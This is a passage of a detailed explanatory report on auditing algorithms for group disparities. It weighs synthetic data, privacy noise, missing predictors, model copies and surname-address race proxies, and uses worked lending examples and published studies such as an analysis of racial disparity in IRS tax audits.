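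Three of the five methods generally raised far too many false alarms when ε was below 5. With 20,000 original records, two of these had false alarm rates close to 5% even at ε = 1, so a lender with a large file and a simple table might avoid the problem. The GAN had very high false alarm rates, which rose as privacy protection weakened. Only the smoothed histogram stayed valid throughout, but it often missed real differences, as it would for the lender.

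Synthetic data also makes results look more precise than they are. Decruyenaere and colleagues treated 45,222 people in Adult, a public dataset about income, as a complete population. They repeatedly sampled 5,000 of them, generated 5,000 synthetic records from each sample, and calculated 95% confidence intervals in the usual way. They did this separately with two generators, CTGAN with its default settings and Synthpop, which predicts each column from earlier ones using simpler statistical models.

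| Share of intervals containing the true value | Real records | Synthpop | CTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 96% | 84% | 12% |
| Average age, corrected interval | | 95% | 13% |
| Effect of age on income | 98% | 71% | 59% |
| Effect of age on income, corrected interval | | 87% | 77% |

The usual interval allows for the chance involved in drawing the synthetic records, but not for the chance involved in drawing the real ones. The correction in the table allows for both. With n real and m synthetic records, it is

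corrected margin = usual margin × √(1 + m/n)

If the lender replaces 10,000 real records with 10,000 synthetic ones, the margin of error on its 15-point gap grows from 2.4 points to 3.4. If it generates 100,000, an auditor who treats them as real records would calculate a margin of 0.8 points, but the corrected margin is 2.5. The auditor can't learn more from the synthetic records than from the 10,000 real ones, however many the lender generates. An auditor who doesn't know how many real records the synthetic data was based on can't make the correction. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) similarly concludes that without disclosures from whoever made the data, analysts are liable to report standard errors that are too small.

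The correction works for simple statistical generators that describe the data properly. It fails for CTGAN because it can't account for the generator's own errors, which shrink too slowly as the original sample grows. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes estimating such errors from comparable past tasks. The lender would need results from earlier audits on both real and synthetic data, which it wouldn't have for a first audit.

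### Joining two datasets into one

The strongest evidence for synthetic audit data comes from a different use, which is supplying characteristics that an organisation never recorded. Many organisations don't record race, so auditors can't detect a racial disparity even from their complete files. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) propose combining an organisation's file with an outside source such as a census. For example, a lender's file might contain savings, occupation and decision, while the census contains occupation and race. Software uses the shared column, occupation, to generate artificial applicants with all four characteristics, and the auditor runs the lender's algorithm on them.

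The researchers tested this on Adult, on COMPAS (records of criminal defendants with risk scores) and on German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). They set aside 30% of each dataset as real test data and divided the columns of the remaining 70% between two files, with one column in both. They compared a model's disparate impact ratio on the synthetic data with its ratio on the real test data. The table shows the difference between the two ratios. It gives a range for the joined data because the researchers tried three ways of joining the files and two choices of shared column.

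| Dataset and comparison | Joined data | All columns independent | CTGAN, trained on complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.000–0.057 | 0.211 | 0.212 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.016–0.079 | 0.138 | 0.351 |
| Adult, race | 0.063–0.144 | 0.390 | 0.003 |
| Adult, sex | 0.002–0.162 | 0.669 | 0.048 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.015–0.068 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| German Credit, age | 0.170–0.218 | 0.195 | 0.199 |

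On COMPAS and Adult, the joined data was much better than assuming independence, and on COMPAS it also beat CTGAN, which had the complete records. On German Credit, it had no clear advantage. An error of 0.144 could change a verdict, since the lender's ratio of 0.75 could come out as low as 0.61 or as high as 0.89.

The best results may be the hardest to repeat. For COMPAS, the column that the two files shared was the defendant's risk score, which no census contains. Both files also came from the same dataset, so they described the same population, whereas loan applicants may differ from the people in a census.

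Two of the three joining methods assume conditional independence. In the lender's case, this means that people in the same occupation have the same distribution of savings and decisions whatever their group:

P(savings, decision, group | occupation) = P(savings, decision | occupation) × P(group | occupation)

Suppose this is false because the lender's algorithm also uses postcodes and gives low scores to the neighbourhoods where group B lives. Half of each group is salaried and half self-employed:

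| | Group A approved | Group B approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 3,000 of 4,000 (75%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 3,600 of 5,000 (72%) |
| Self-employed | 1,800 of 4,000 (45%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 2,100 of 5,000 (42%) |
| All | 60% | 45% | 57% |

The lender's file contains only the last column, and the census shows only that both groups have the same mix of occupations. The joined data therefore gives each group an approval rate of ½ × 72% + ½ × 42% = 57%. The 15-point gap disappears even though both sources are accurate, because the whole disparity is between people in the same occupation.

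A follow-up, *Beyond Internal Data: Bounding and Estimating Fairness from Incomplete Data* (2025), drops the assumption and calculates every result that the two sources allow. In 25,000 simulated audits, the range always contained the true selection-rate gap, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average. The average of the possible gaps is an unreliable estimate for a single audit. Its errors nearly cancelled out across all the simulations, averaging less than a point, but they had a standard deviation of 15 points, as much as the lender's entire gap.

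Sometimes the range is still enough for an auditor to reach a verdict. In a test on the Adult dataset, every possible disparate impact ratio was below 0.8. In the lender's case, the range would be useless, because the last column of the table is compatible with any approval rate for group B from 0% to 100%.

### Why synthetic records aren't automatically private

A generator can memorise real applicants' records and produce near copies of them. Its output can also reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is called membership disclosure. In a membership inference attack, the attacker trains many generators, some with that person's record and some without, to learn how its presence changes the output. In *Synthetic is all you need* (2023), attackers who had only the synthetic data were right an average of 65.5% of the time about whether the most vulnerable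 records had been used in training, compared with 50% for random guessing.

People with unusual records face more risk from privacy attacks on synthetic data than most people do. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which four of five unusual records were vulnerable, while five records chosen at random had almost perfect protection. In an audit, the unusual records will often belong to members of small minorities, and a generator that imitates those few records too closely may expose the people they describe.

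One failed attack isn't enough for an organisation to show that its synthetic records protect privacy. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) compared attacks on nine generators and 57 datasets, and no attack was consistently the best.

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who can get accurate enough answers to about as many simple questions as there are people in a dataset can reconstruct most people's secret values. A synthetic file that gave accurate answers to every question would therefore expose the people in the original dataset, so it is mathematically impossible for a seller to keep a promise of both full analytical value and full privacy.

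Differential privacy guarantees a level of privacy, and once the lender has released a synthetic file made with it, the auditor can analyse the file as often as they like without using up more of the privacy budget. But the generator divides that budget among its tables, which makes each table noisier. If it splits a total ε of 1 evenly among all 45 pairs of ten columns, the noise will typically move group B's approval rate by about 2.3 points, compared with 0.05 points if the whole budget went to one table.

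### Rerunning the analysis on the real records

With a verification server, the auditor explores a synthetic file, writes the analysis, and submits the code, which the data holder then runs on the real records. Some servers return the actual estimate, usually with noise, while others report only whether the synthetic result was close, for instance whether the gap in the real data is within 3 points of the gap in the synthetic data.

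This largely solves the statistical problems, because the final figure comes from real applicants. Montoya Perez and colleagues also ran a differentially private test directly on their original data, and its false alarm rate stayed near 5% at every sample size and ε they tested. The noise added for privacy would barely widen the margin of error on the lender's gap, even at ε = 0.1.

An auditor who reruns only the comparisons that looked suspicious in the synthetic file will catch false alarms but miss disparities that the synthetic data hides. The auditor should therefore list the main comparisons before seeing the synthetic data and submit them all to the server, whatever the synthetic data shows. The server also needs a privacy budget, like any system that answers repeated queries. And the auditor has to trust that the lender ran the code on the complete, unaltered records.

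### Sound uses, and what a verdict would need

Synthetic records are well suited to writing and testing code. The auditor can use them to learn the column names and formats, find mistakes in the code, and have the analysis ready before using limited time with the real data. Synthetic records can also help with planning, such as deciding which groups to compare. But the auditor shouldn't use the gap in the synthetic records to decide how many real records to request. If the generator had shrunk the lender's gap from 15 points to 5, the auditor would ask for 4,800 randomly drawn records when 540 would be enough.

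Kulynych and colleagues accept synthetic data for exploration, provided everyone knows that the results may be wrong. For firm conclusions, they consider it suitable only when the holder knows the intended analyses in advance and uses a generator designed to preserve them. Their example is the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau built its synthetic records around a chosen set of statistics. A lender that wanted an auditor to base a verdict on synthetic records would have to document at least the following:

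| Item | What the lender should state |
|---|---|
| Links | Which combinations of columns the generator reproduces directly, including group with decision and with each column by which the auditor will split the results |
| Accuracy | How far each group's synthetic approval rate is from the real one |
| Numbers | How many real and synthetic records there are in each group |
| Privacy | The value of ε, whether it applies to each application or each person, and how the generator divided it |
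| Adjustments | Any fairness correction, and any records removed or repaired afterwards |
| Selection | How many synthetic files the lender generated, and how it chose the one it released |

The last item matters because generating another file takes almost no effort. If the lender made 100 files of 500 records each from a perfectly accurate model, the smallest gap among them would typically be about 1 point.

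The accuracy item undermines the case for using synthetic data at all, because once the lender states how far each synthetic approval rate is from the real one, the auditor can work out the real rate. Kulynych and colleagues make the same objection more generally, arguing that a data holder who knows the analysis in advance and can check the synthetic answer against the real one could share the real answer instead. For the selection-rate gap, the lender could share four counts with a little noise added.

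## Five ways of degrading audit data compared in one experiment

Zaccour and colleagues compared the effects of five ways of degrading data on the same audits: adding noise to totals, sharing fewer records, leaving out columns that the algorithm uses, losing values from one group's records, and replacing the records with synthetic ones. They also ran each audit on intact data to measure how far each change moved the result.

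### The two simulated audits

The researchers used two public datasets and took the roles of both the organisation and the auditor. The Georgia data comes from a 2021 contest to forecast reoffending, held by the US National Institute of Justice. *Challenge Accepted?* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) criticises the contest. The New York data comes from a census survey and covers people on low incomes.

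| | Georgia parole | New York health coverage |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25,835 | 221,702 |
| Groups compared | 14,847 black, 10,988 white | 45,515 black or Native American, 176,187 white |
| What the model predicts | Reoffending within three years of release | Having public health insurance |
| Accuracy | 68% | 77% |
| Records the auditor gets | about 7,750 | about 66,500 |
| Main measure | Selection-rate gap | Average odds difference |

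A positive prediction can harm people in both New York and the parole system. The imagined New York agency uses the model to find people who need coverage, so someone the model wrongly predicts to be covered misses out on help. The researchers used the selection-rate gap for Georgia because reoffending in the data means being rearrested by police, and rearrests have a history of racial bias.

They split people's records at random 100 times, each time giving 70% to the organisation to train its model and 30% to the auditor. They measured uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant redrawing the auditor's records at random 500 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap after each redraw. The 95% interval from intact data is the baseline interval, which stands in for the truth.

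Both models had fairly small racial gaps. To create large ones, the researchers changed people's recorded race, moving 95% of the people with a positive prediction into the disadvantaged group and the rest into the other group. Group membership in these cases therefore depends directly on the model's predictions, which makes some of the results hard to apply to real algorithms.

The auditor had one of three levels of access:

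| Level | What the auditor has | Similar real audit |
|---|---|---|
| A | A confusion matrix for each group | |
| B | Individual records with groups and true outcomes, plus the model's predictions or a way to obtain them | ProPublica's 2016 audit of the COMPAS risk scores |
| C | Individual records with groups and true outcomes, and knowledge of the type of model and its settings, but no predictions | La Quadrature du Net's 2023 audit of the French family allowance fund |

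### An estimate outside the interval, or a wrong verdict

The study measures the share of estimates from degraded data that fall inside the baseline interval. It also checks whether the auditor reaches the same verdict as with intact data, finding either a gap against the same group or no gap. The lender's gap is 15 points with a margin of 2.4, so an estimate of 11 falls outside the interval but still leads to the same verdict.

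The first yardstick is very strict for large files. The margin formula gives the selection-rate gap a margin of about 2 points in the Georgia audit file and less than 1 point in the New York one. An estimate can therefore fall outside the interval even when the error is too small to change how anyone would interpret the result.

The table gives the results by the first yardstick. Noisy totals are access level A, and everything else is level B.

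| Share of estimates inside the baseline interval | Georgia, small gap | Georgia, large gap | New York, small gap | New York, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy totals, all records, ε = 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy totals, all records, ε = 0.05 | 94% | 63% | 99% | 73% |
| Noisy totals, 1,000 records, ε = 1 | 65% | 52% | 32% | 20% |
| Noisy totals, 1,000 records, ε = 0.05 | 28% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
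| 30% of the records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| 3% of the records | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| 1 predictor missing | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| 6 predictors missing | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| 12 predictors missing | 54% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1% of one group's values missing | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| 5% of one group's values missing | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% of one group's values missing | 4% | under 1% | 24% | under 1% |
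| Synthetic, Gaussian copula | 14% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Synthetic, CTGAN | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |
| Synthetic, CopulaGAN | 6% | under 1% | 7% | under 1% |
| Synthetic, PrivBayes | 7% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Zaccour and colleagues judge wrong verdicts mainly from charts rather than tabulating them in the same way, so their statements about verdicts are less precise.

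### Noise and small samples

Noisy totals met both standards when they covered all the records. With 1,000 records, many estimates fell outside the baseline interval, mostly because the sample was small. Sampling error alone would leave about 52% of Georgia estimates and 19% of New York estimates inside the interval, close to what the researchers found at ε = 1. They considered wrong verdicts highly unlikely with 1,000 records if ε was at least 0.5.

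A budget of 0.05 is too small for 1,000 records because the noise would typically move the Georgia gap by about 9 points. The researchers found this budget sufficient with more than 5,000 records. However, their preprint's small-gap figures for 5,000 records are unreliable because they are identical to those for 1,000. A second table confirms some of the 1,000-record figures, so the 5,000-record figures are probably a copying error.

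Sharing fewer records made the estimates vary more but did not shift their median. The researchers considered samples of fewer than about 1,000 records risky. When the true gap was 7 points, over 10% of 1,000-record samples showed a gap in the opposite direction.

This rate is higher than sampling error would explain. A random 1,000 people from the Georgia file would include about 575 black and 425 white people, and the model predicts that about 70% of people will reoffend. The margin of error on the gap is 5.7 points, so only about one sample in 100 should reverse it. If the researchers counted every bootstrap redraw, sampling error would enter each result twice, but the rate would still be only 4 or 5%. The published 10% is best treated as an upper estimate.

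An auditor who relies on the 95% interval would almost never report this gap in the wrong direction, but would fail to detect it in about a third of samples of 1,000.

Some audits need more than 1,000 records. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, estimates that an audit needs roughly 8,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in true positive rates. With 1,000 per group, the chance was 15%. None of the 78 subgroups in the study's data reached 8,000 people, and the median subgroup had 308.

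*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* points out that some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect a disparity. The lender rejects 43% of all applicants, so by chance alone it would reject everyone in a group of three 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

### Missing predictors

The researchers removed predictors from the auditor's file, from least to most important, and ran the model on what remained. Both datasets had 18 predictors. Estimates became unreliable after five to seven minor predictors were removed in Georgia, where a few predictors dominate, and after only two or three in New York. Losing minor predictors seldom changed the verdict, but losing the main ones could hide even a large gap.

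In the large-gap Georgia case, removing the least important predictor left only 12% of estimates inside the baseline interval. The artificial groups probably explain much of this. The intact model's predictions determined who was in which group, so every prediction that changes weakens the connection between predictions and group membership.

Suppose a missing column reverses 10% of the lender's approvals and 10% of its rejections in each group. By the same arithmetic, the approval rates become 58% and 46%, and the gap shrinks by a fifth, to 12 points. That is just outside the lender's baseline interval, but the auditor would still find that group B does worse. With a real algorithm, a missing column could change more decisions in one group than in the other, so the gap could shrink further or grow.

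As with the lender's missing income column, the danger arises only when auditors run the model themselves. They often don't know the full list of predictors, so they may not realise that one is missing.

Missing predictors distorted audit estimates more when the organisation had trained its model with differential privacy. Zaccour and colleagues tested this with random forests, which are also built from decision trees. Accuracy in Georgia fell from 67% to between 62% and 64%, and in the large-gap cases the estimates moved further from the baseline than they did with ordinary models, whatever the privacy budget. Training with differential privacy protects the people whose records trained the model, but not necessarily the people in the audit file.

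### Values missing from one group only

Next, the researchers deleted between 1% and 60% of the values in the five most important columns, but only for the disadvantaged group. The deletions exaggerated the disparity where the intact data showed parity, which could cause a false alarm, and slightly understated it where the gap was large. With 20% of the values deleted, at most 24% of estimates fell inside the baseline interval in any of the four cases, though the verdict could still be right.

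In a summary of the study, Zaccour and colleagues argue that incomplete data tends to hide disparities, so people should take an alarming finding seriously even if the data is imperfect. This advice is reasonable when predictors are missing, but less safe when one group's records have more missing values than the other's, since the simulations then showed exaggerated gaps. An auditor should compare the groups' rates of missing values before deciding which way the error is likely to go.

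### Synthetic records

The researchers fitted four generators to 7,500 Georgia records and 20,000 New York records, and made 100 synthetic files with each. Three of the generators are described above. The fourth, CopulaGAN, combines elements of a Gaussian copula and CTGAN. In the large-gap cases, almost no estimates from any of the four fell inside the baseline interval.

PrivBayes did worst on the second measure. Its records always suggested parity, and its intervals were the same whether the true gap was small or large. The other three generators preserved some of the difference between small and large gaps but understated the gaps.

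Weaker privacy protection didn't improve PrivBayes's results, which were almost identical at ε = 1 and ε = 5. Similarly, in Andrey and colleagues' census data, raising ε from 1 to 100 reduced PrivBayes's error for black men only from 16.1 to 14.3.

The large-gap cases may be unfairly hard for generators, although the generators did little better on the small-gap cases, which used people's real race. In the large-gap cases, group membership follows the model's prediction, which depends on up to 18 columns at once. A generator that keeps only the strongest links between columns would lose most of that relationship. A real disparity that comes mainly through one column, such as postcode, might survive better.

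PrivBayes appeared to succeed only in the small-gap Georgia case, where 84% of its estimates of the gap in true positive rates fell inside the baseline interval at ε = 1. This is weak evidence in its favour, because a generator whose data always suggest parity will look accurate whenever the gap is small.

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment, but Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, ran a similar test with another generator. They propose that an auditor receive the real records, make a synthetic copy at once, and delete the originals. Their generator links the columns in a tree, as MST does, and they used ε = 1. They ran existing models on real records and on 100 synthetic files, and compared the selection-rate gaps between men and women:

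| Dataset and type of model | Gap in real records | Gap in synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 19.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 17.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Adult, logistic regression | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| COMPAS, random forest | 13.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Diabetes, random forest | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

Yuan and Wang conclude that synthetic data generally preserves fairness properties, because the difference between real and synthetic results, averaged over six measures, was below 0.1 for every model. But this average can hide a large error in one measure. For the first model in the table, it was 0.078 even though the selection-rate gap had almost vanished. Their figures support the opposite conclusion, at least for selection-rate gaps.

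Synthetic records can also overstate a gap. In the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates grew from 2.5 points to 8.0, and the gap in true positive rates grew from 1.8 to 8.3. Yuan and Wang report that the results would have been more accurate if the generator had linked the protected attribute directly to the true outcome.

AIM, a newer generator that neither study tested, might do better than the ones they used. In Andrey and colleagues' comparison, it described every group more accurately than PrivBayes. They also trained models on records AIM generated at ε = 1 and measured how well these models ranked people by income on real data. Compared with models trained on real records, the chance of ranking a random high earner above a random lower earner was 1.2 percentage points lower for white men and 2.0 points lower for black men. This is encouraging, but a model can rank people well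 and still give the wrong selection-rate gap, so AIM would need to be tested on audits before auditors could rely on it.

### Rebuilding the model

At access level C, the auditor has no predictions, so they train a copy of the model on 70% of their records and measure the copy's gap on the other 30%. For the lender, this would leave 3,000 of the 10,000 records to measure the gap, and the margin of error would grow from 2.4 to 4.4 points.

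In the sample-size experiment, Zaccour and colleagues found that a copy was as reliable as the original when they measured both on the same number of records. But to get about 90% of Georgia estimates inside the baseline interval, the auditor would need roughly 20,000 records, about 160% more than the 7,750 in the baseline audit.

The evidence for copies is weaker when the gap is large. With 30% of the baseline number of records, about 70% of large-gap estimates from copies fell inside the interval. When the data lacked just one minor predictor, or 1% of one group's values, none did. Such small losses can't plausibly cause so large a drop. One possible explanation is that the researchers assigned the artificial groups from the copy's predictions in the first experiment and from the original model's in the others. A copy that disagrees with the original about some people would then understate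 the gap automatically. The paper reports that copies systematically underestimated large gaps in the missing-predictor experiment, and that losing more predictors made little further difference.

The copy in this study was also unusually good, because the auditor knew the original model's type and settings and had data from the same population. Zaccour and colleagues warn that the method is likely to mislead auditors under less ideal conditions. Lending adds a further problem, because the copy is trained on true outcomes, which the lender doesn't have for rejected applicants. Even with those outcomes, the copy would show how a model of that type treats the groups, and could miss a bias that came from the lender's own training data.

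An auditor who can query the real model can instead train a copy on its answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes a procedure in which the auditor chooses queries on which the remaining candidate models disagree, rules out candidates whose answers don't match the real model's, and measures the gap on one that is left. The paper calls this approach inefficient and warns that the copy may expose the organisation's confidential model.

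In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a copy of the language model HateBERT showed a disparity similar to the original's only after about 500 to 750 queries. With that many answers, an auditor of a simple yes-or-no decision could often measure the disparity directly, without a copy. For the lender, 500 queries split evenly between the groups would give a margin of error of 9 percentage points.

### How far the results apply

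The researchers studied each defect separately and expect that several together would probably make a dataset unusable. Even two moderate defects can add up. An auditor with a random 500 of the lender's records would miss the 15-point gap about one time in four. If a missing column also shrank the gap to 12 points, the auditor would miss it about two times in five.

Both datasets are from the United States, and each audit compares two large racial groups. The smaller group makes up 43% of the Georgia file and 21% of the New York file. Zaccour and colleagues expect audits of combined groups, such as women of one ethnicity, to need more detailed and better data. They say auditors need at least several hundred records per group even when the data is otherwise good. Models that give a score or choose among several categories may also be harder to audit.

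The simulated auditors always knew the true outcomes, which real auditors often don't. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, used the selection-rate gap in one audit because it was refused the true outcomes on privacy grounds. The simulated auditors also knew everyone's race, but most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or their records are inconsistent.

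## When race or sex is missing and has to be guessed

Many organisations don't know the race or sex of the people in their data. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, although *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that lenders may invite applicants to volunteer it for compliance checks. Health organisations often lack the data because it is expensive to collect and patients fear discrimination, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019). Other organisations have the data but consider it too sensitive to share.

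Leaving race out protects people, because nobody can leak or misuse a label that doesn't exist. But an algorithm that doesn't use race can still treat groups differently by using postcodes or incomes. The lender's 15-point gap would remain, and an auditor who knew only that the lender approved 5,700 of 10,000 applicants couldn't measure it.

The usual workaround is a proxy, a guess at the protected attribute based on other information. For instance, auditors can guess sex from first names, and race from surnames and addresses.

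### Surname, address and Bayes' rule

The best-known proxy for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a car-loan case against Ally Bank that led to a $98 million settlement. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reports that insurance regulators are also considering the use of inferred race, in a draft testing framework in Colorado and a circular in New York.

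BISG starts with the probability suggested by a person's surname and updates it with their address:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

For one of the lender's applicants, the calculation might go as follows:

1. Census tables show that 30% of people with the applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A.
2. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.2% of all members of group B and 0.05% of all members of group A.
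3. The product for group B is 0.30 × 0.002 = 0.0006, and for group A it is 0.70 × 0.0005 = 0.00035.
4. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is 0.0006/(0.0006 + 0.00035), or 63%.

The formula assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. Xin and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. A later version of the method also uses first names.

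*STRATA* (2025), which presents a newer model, reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG among Florida voters. But an overall rate can hide large differences between groups. Xin and colleagues applied the version of BISG that includes first names to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. By their counts, it was right for 81% of all voters and 91% of white voters, but only 65% of Black voters. It labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

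The paper itself gives accuracies of 86% for white voters and 74% for Black voters, but these are the shares of people with each label who really belong to that group. An auditor needs both kinds of figure to work out how the errors affect a gap between groups.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose the lender's auditor uses software that labels 10% of group A as B and 20% of group B as A, regardless of the lender's decisions:

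| | Really group A, approved | Really group B, approved | All with this label, approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 4,320 of 7,200 | 180 of 400 | 4,500 of 7,600 | 59.2% |
| Labelled B | 480 of 800 | 720 of 1,600 | 1,200 of 2,400 | 50.0% |

The guessed labels are right for 88% of applicants, yet the measured gap shrinks from 15 points to 9.2. The disparate impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule.

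Xin and colleagues show that the result for each label is a weighted average of the results for the real groups. A third of the people labelled B are from group A, so the approval rate for label B is ⅔ × 45% + ⅓ × 60% = 50%.

If errors have nothing to do with decisions, the shrinkage follows a simple formula:

measured gap = true gap × (share of A labels that are right + share of B labels that are right − 1)

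For the lender, the measured gap is 15 × (0.947 + 0.667 − 1) = 9.2 points. As with randomised response, an auditor who knew how often each label was right could undo the bias by dividing this gap by 0.614.

### Errors related to the decision can exaggerate it

In practice, the errors often are related to the decision. BISG relies on addresses, and where people live is connected to their income and so to their chance of getting a loan. Suppose all the lender's applicants live in two districts, and the auditor assigns everyone to the larger group in their district:

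| | Group A approved | Group B approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (everyone labelled A) | 4,440 of 7,200 (62%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 4,660 of 7,600 (61.3%) |
| South (everyone labelled B) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 680 of 1,600 (42.5%) | 1,040 of 2,400 (43.3%) |

The auditor again mislabels 10% of group A and 20% of group B, but now measures a gap of 18 points instead of 9.2. The mislabelled members of group A live in the south and do worse than the rest of their group, so losing them raises the rate for label A. The mislabelled members of group B live in the north and do better than the rest of theirs, so losing them lowers the rate for label B. If the auditor assumed random errors and divided by 0.614, the estimate would rise to 29.3 points.

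Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70% of people belong to the advantaged group, and nobody in an equally large poor neighbourhood, where 30% do. The true gap in approval rates between the groups is 40 percentage points, but labelling everyone as a member of their neighbourhood's majority group makes it 100. In their second example, the disadvantaged group has the higher approval rate within each neighbourhood but a rate 10 points lower overall, and labelling people the same way exaggerates that gap to 46 points.

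Xin and colleagues found both effects in car insurance prices. They assigned each North Carolina voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode area. The table shows how much higher each group's premiums were than white voters'. The middle column shows only the effect of mixing the groups together, assuming the errors were otherwise unrelated to price.

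| Extra monthly premium | Reported race | Mixing alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic voters | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian voters | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Guessed race exaggerated one gap and understated the other two, in the same data and with the same software. Even after adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood measures of income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with guessed race. These premiums depend directly on postcode, which is also used to guess race, so the exaggeration might be smaller for decisions that depend less on location.

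### One label each, or a share of both

An auditor can set a cut-off and label only people whose probability of belonging to a group exceeds it. With a cut-off of 80%, nobody in the lender's southern district would get a label, because only two thirds of its applicants belong to group B. The auditor would then have no one to compare with group A.

Chen and colleagues tested cut-offs on about 17 million US mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race. They guessed race from only the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, since the public records omit surnames. The cut-off method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and higher cut-offs generally overstated them more. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The researchers warn against simply choosing a low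 cut-off, because its smaller error came from opposing biases that happened to cancel.

The alternative is to count each person partly in each group. An applicant with a 63% probability of belonging to group B counts as 0.63 of a person there and 0.37 of a person in group A. With p for each applicant's probability, and a decision of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the estimate is

group B's approval rate = sum of (p × decision) / sum of p

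In the two-district example, each northern applicant has a 5.3% probability of belonging to group B, and each southern applicant has a 66.7% probability. Weighting applicants by these probabilities gives approval rates of 59.5% for group A and 46.9% for group B, a gap of 12.6 points. This estimate misses part of the true gap because weighting treats both groups within a district as having the same approval rate.

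Weighting is accurate when people with the same surname and address have the same chance of approval whatever their group. If group A does better even among neighbours with the same surname, weighting understates the gap, as it did in the mortgage data. Chen and colleagues prove that such differences are the method's only source of bias if the probabilities are right. The assumption that there are no such differences also hid the lender's gap when Ramineni and colleagues' method was used to join the lender's file to a census.

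The bias can be large. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites a study of small-business loans in which weighting by BISG probabilities gave an approval-rate gap of 1.4 points. Weighting by race probabilities estimated from images of the applicants gave a gap of 2.3 points. LinkedIn's *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) also uses probabilities, adapting standard disparity measures to take each member's estimated probabilities instead of a single label.

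### Racial disparity in US tax audits

When two estimates have opposite biases, the true value can be expected to lie between them. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to study whom the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects for tax audits, which are official checks of tax returns. The IRS doesn't collect data on taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods.

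Their first estimate used weighting. For the second, they fitted a straight line relating the chance of an audit to the probability that a taxpayer is Black, and compared its values at 0% and 100%. For the lender, the line connects the two districts. Approval falls by 18 points as the share of group B rises by 61.4 points, so extending the line from 0% to 100% gives a gap of 29.3 points. The true gap of 15 points is between this estimate and the 12.6 points from weighting.

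The truth is certain to be between the two estimates, apart from sampling error, under two conditions:

- Among people with the same estimated probability, the disadvantaged group fares worse.
- Within each group, people with a higher estimated probability of belonging to the disadvantaged group fare worse.

The lender meets both conditions, because Group B has the lower approval rate in each district and each group has a lower approval rate in the south. If both conditions were reversed, the estimates would swap places, but the true value would still lie between them. If only one held, both estimates would err in the same direction and the true value would be outside the range. The probabilities also have to be accurate for the people in the data, which they may not be if, for example, a lender's applicants differ from their neighbours.

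Elzayn and colleagues applied this to about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000. They estimate that the audit rate was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for others, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. This large disparity arose even though the IRS doesn't use race to select returns.

The researchers needed to know some people's real race to check the two conditions, so they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include it. They found that both conditions held overall. Voter records from six other states gave similar results.

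The conditions can still fail for part of the population. The researchers couldn't confirm the second condition for taxpayers who don't claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for people on low and middle incomes. In the North Carolina data, the true gap for this group was slightly above the higher estimate. An auditor who splits the results by product or sex should therefore check the conditions for each part.

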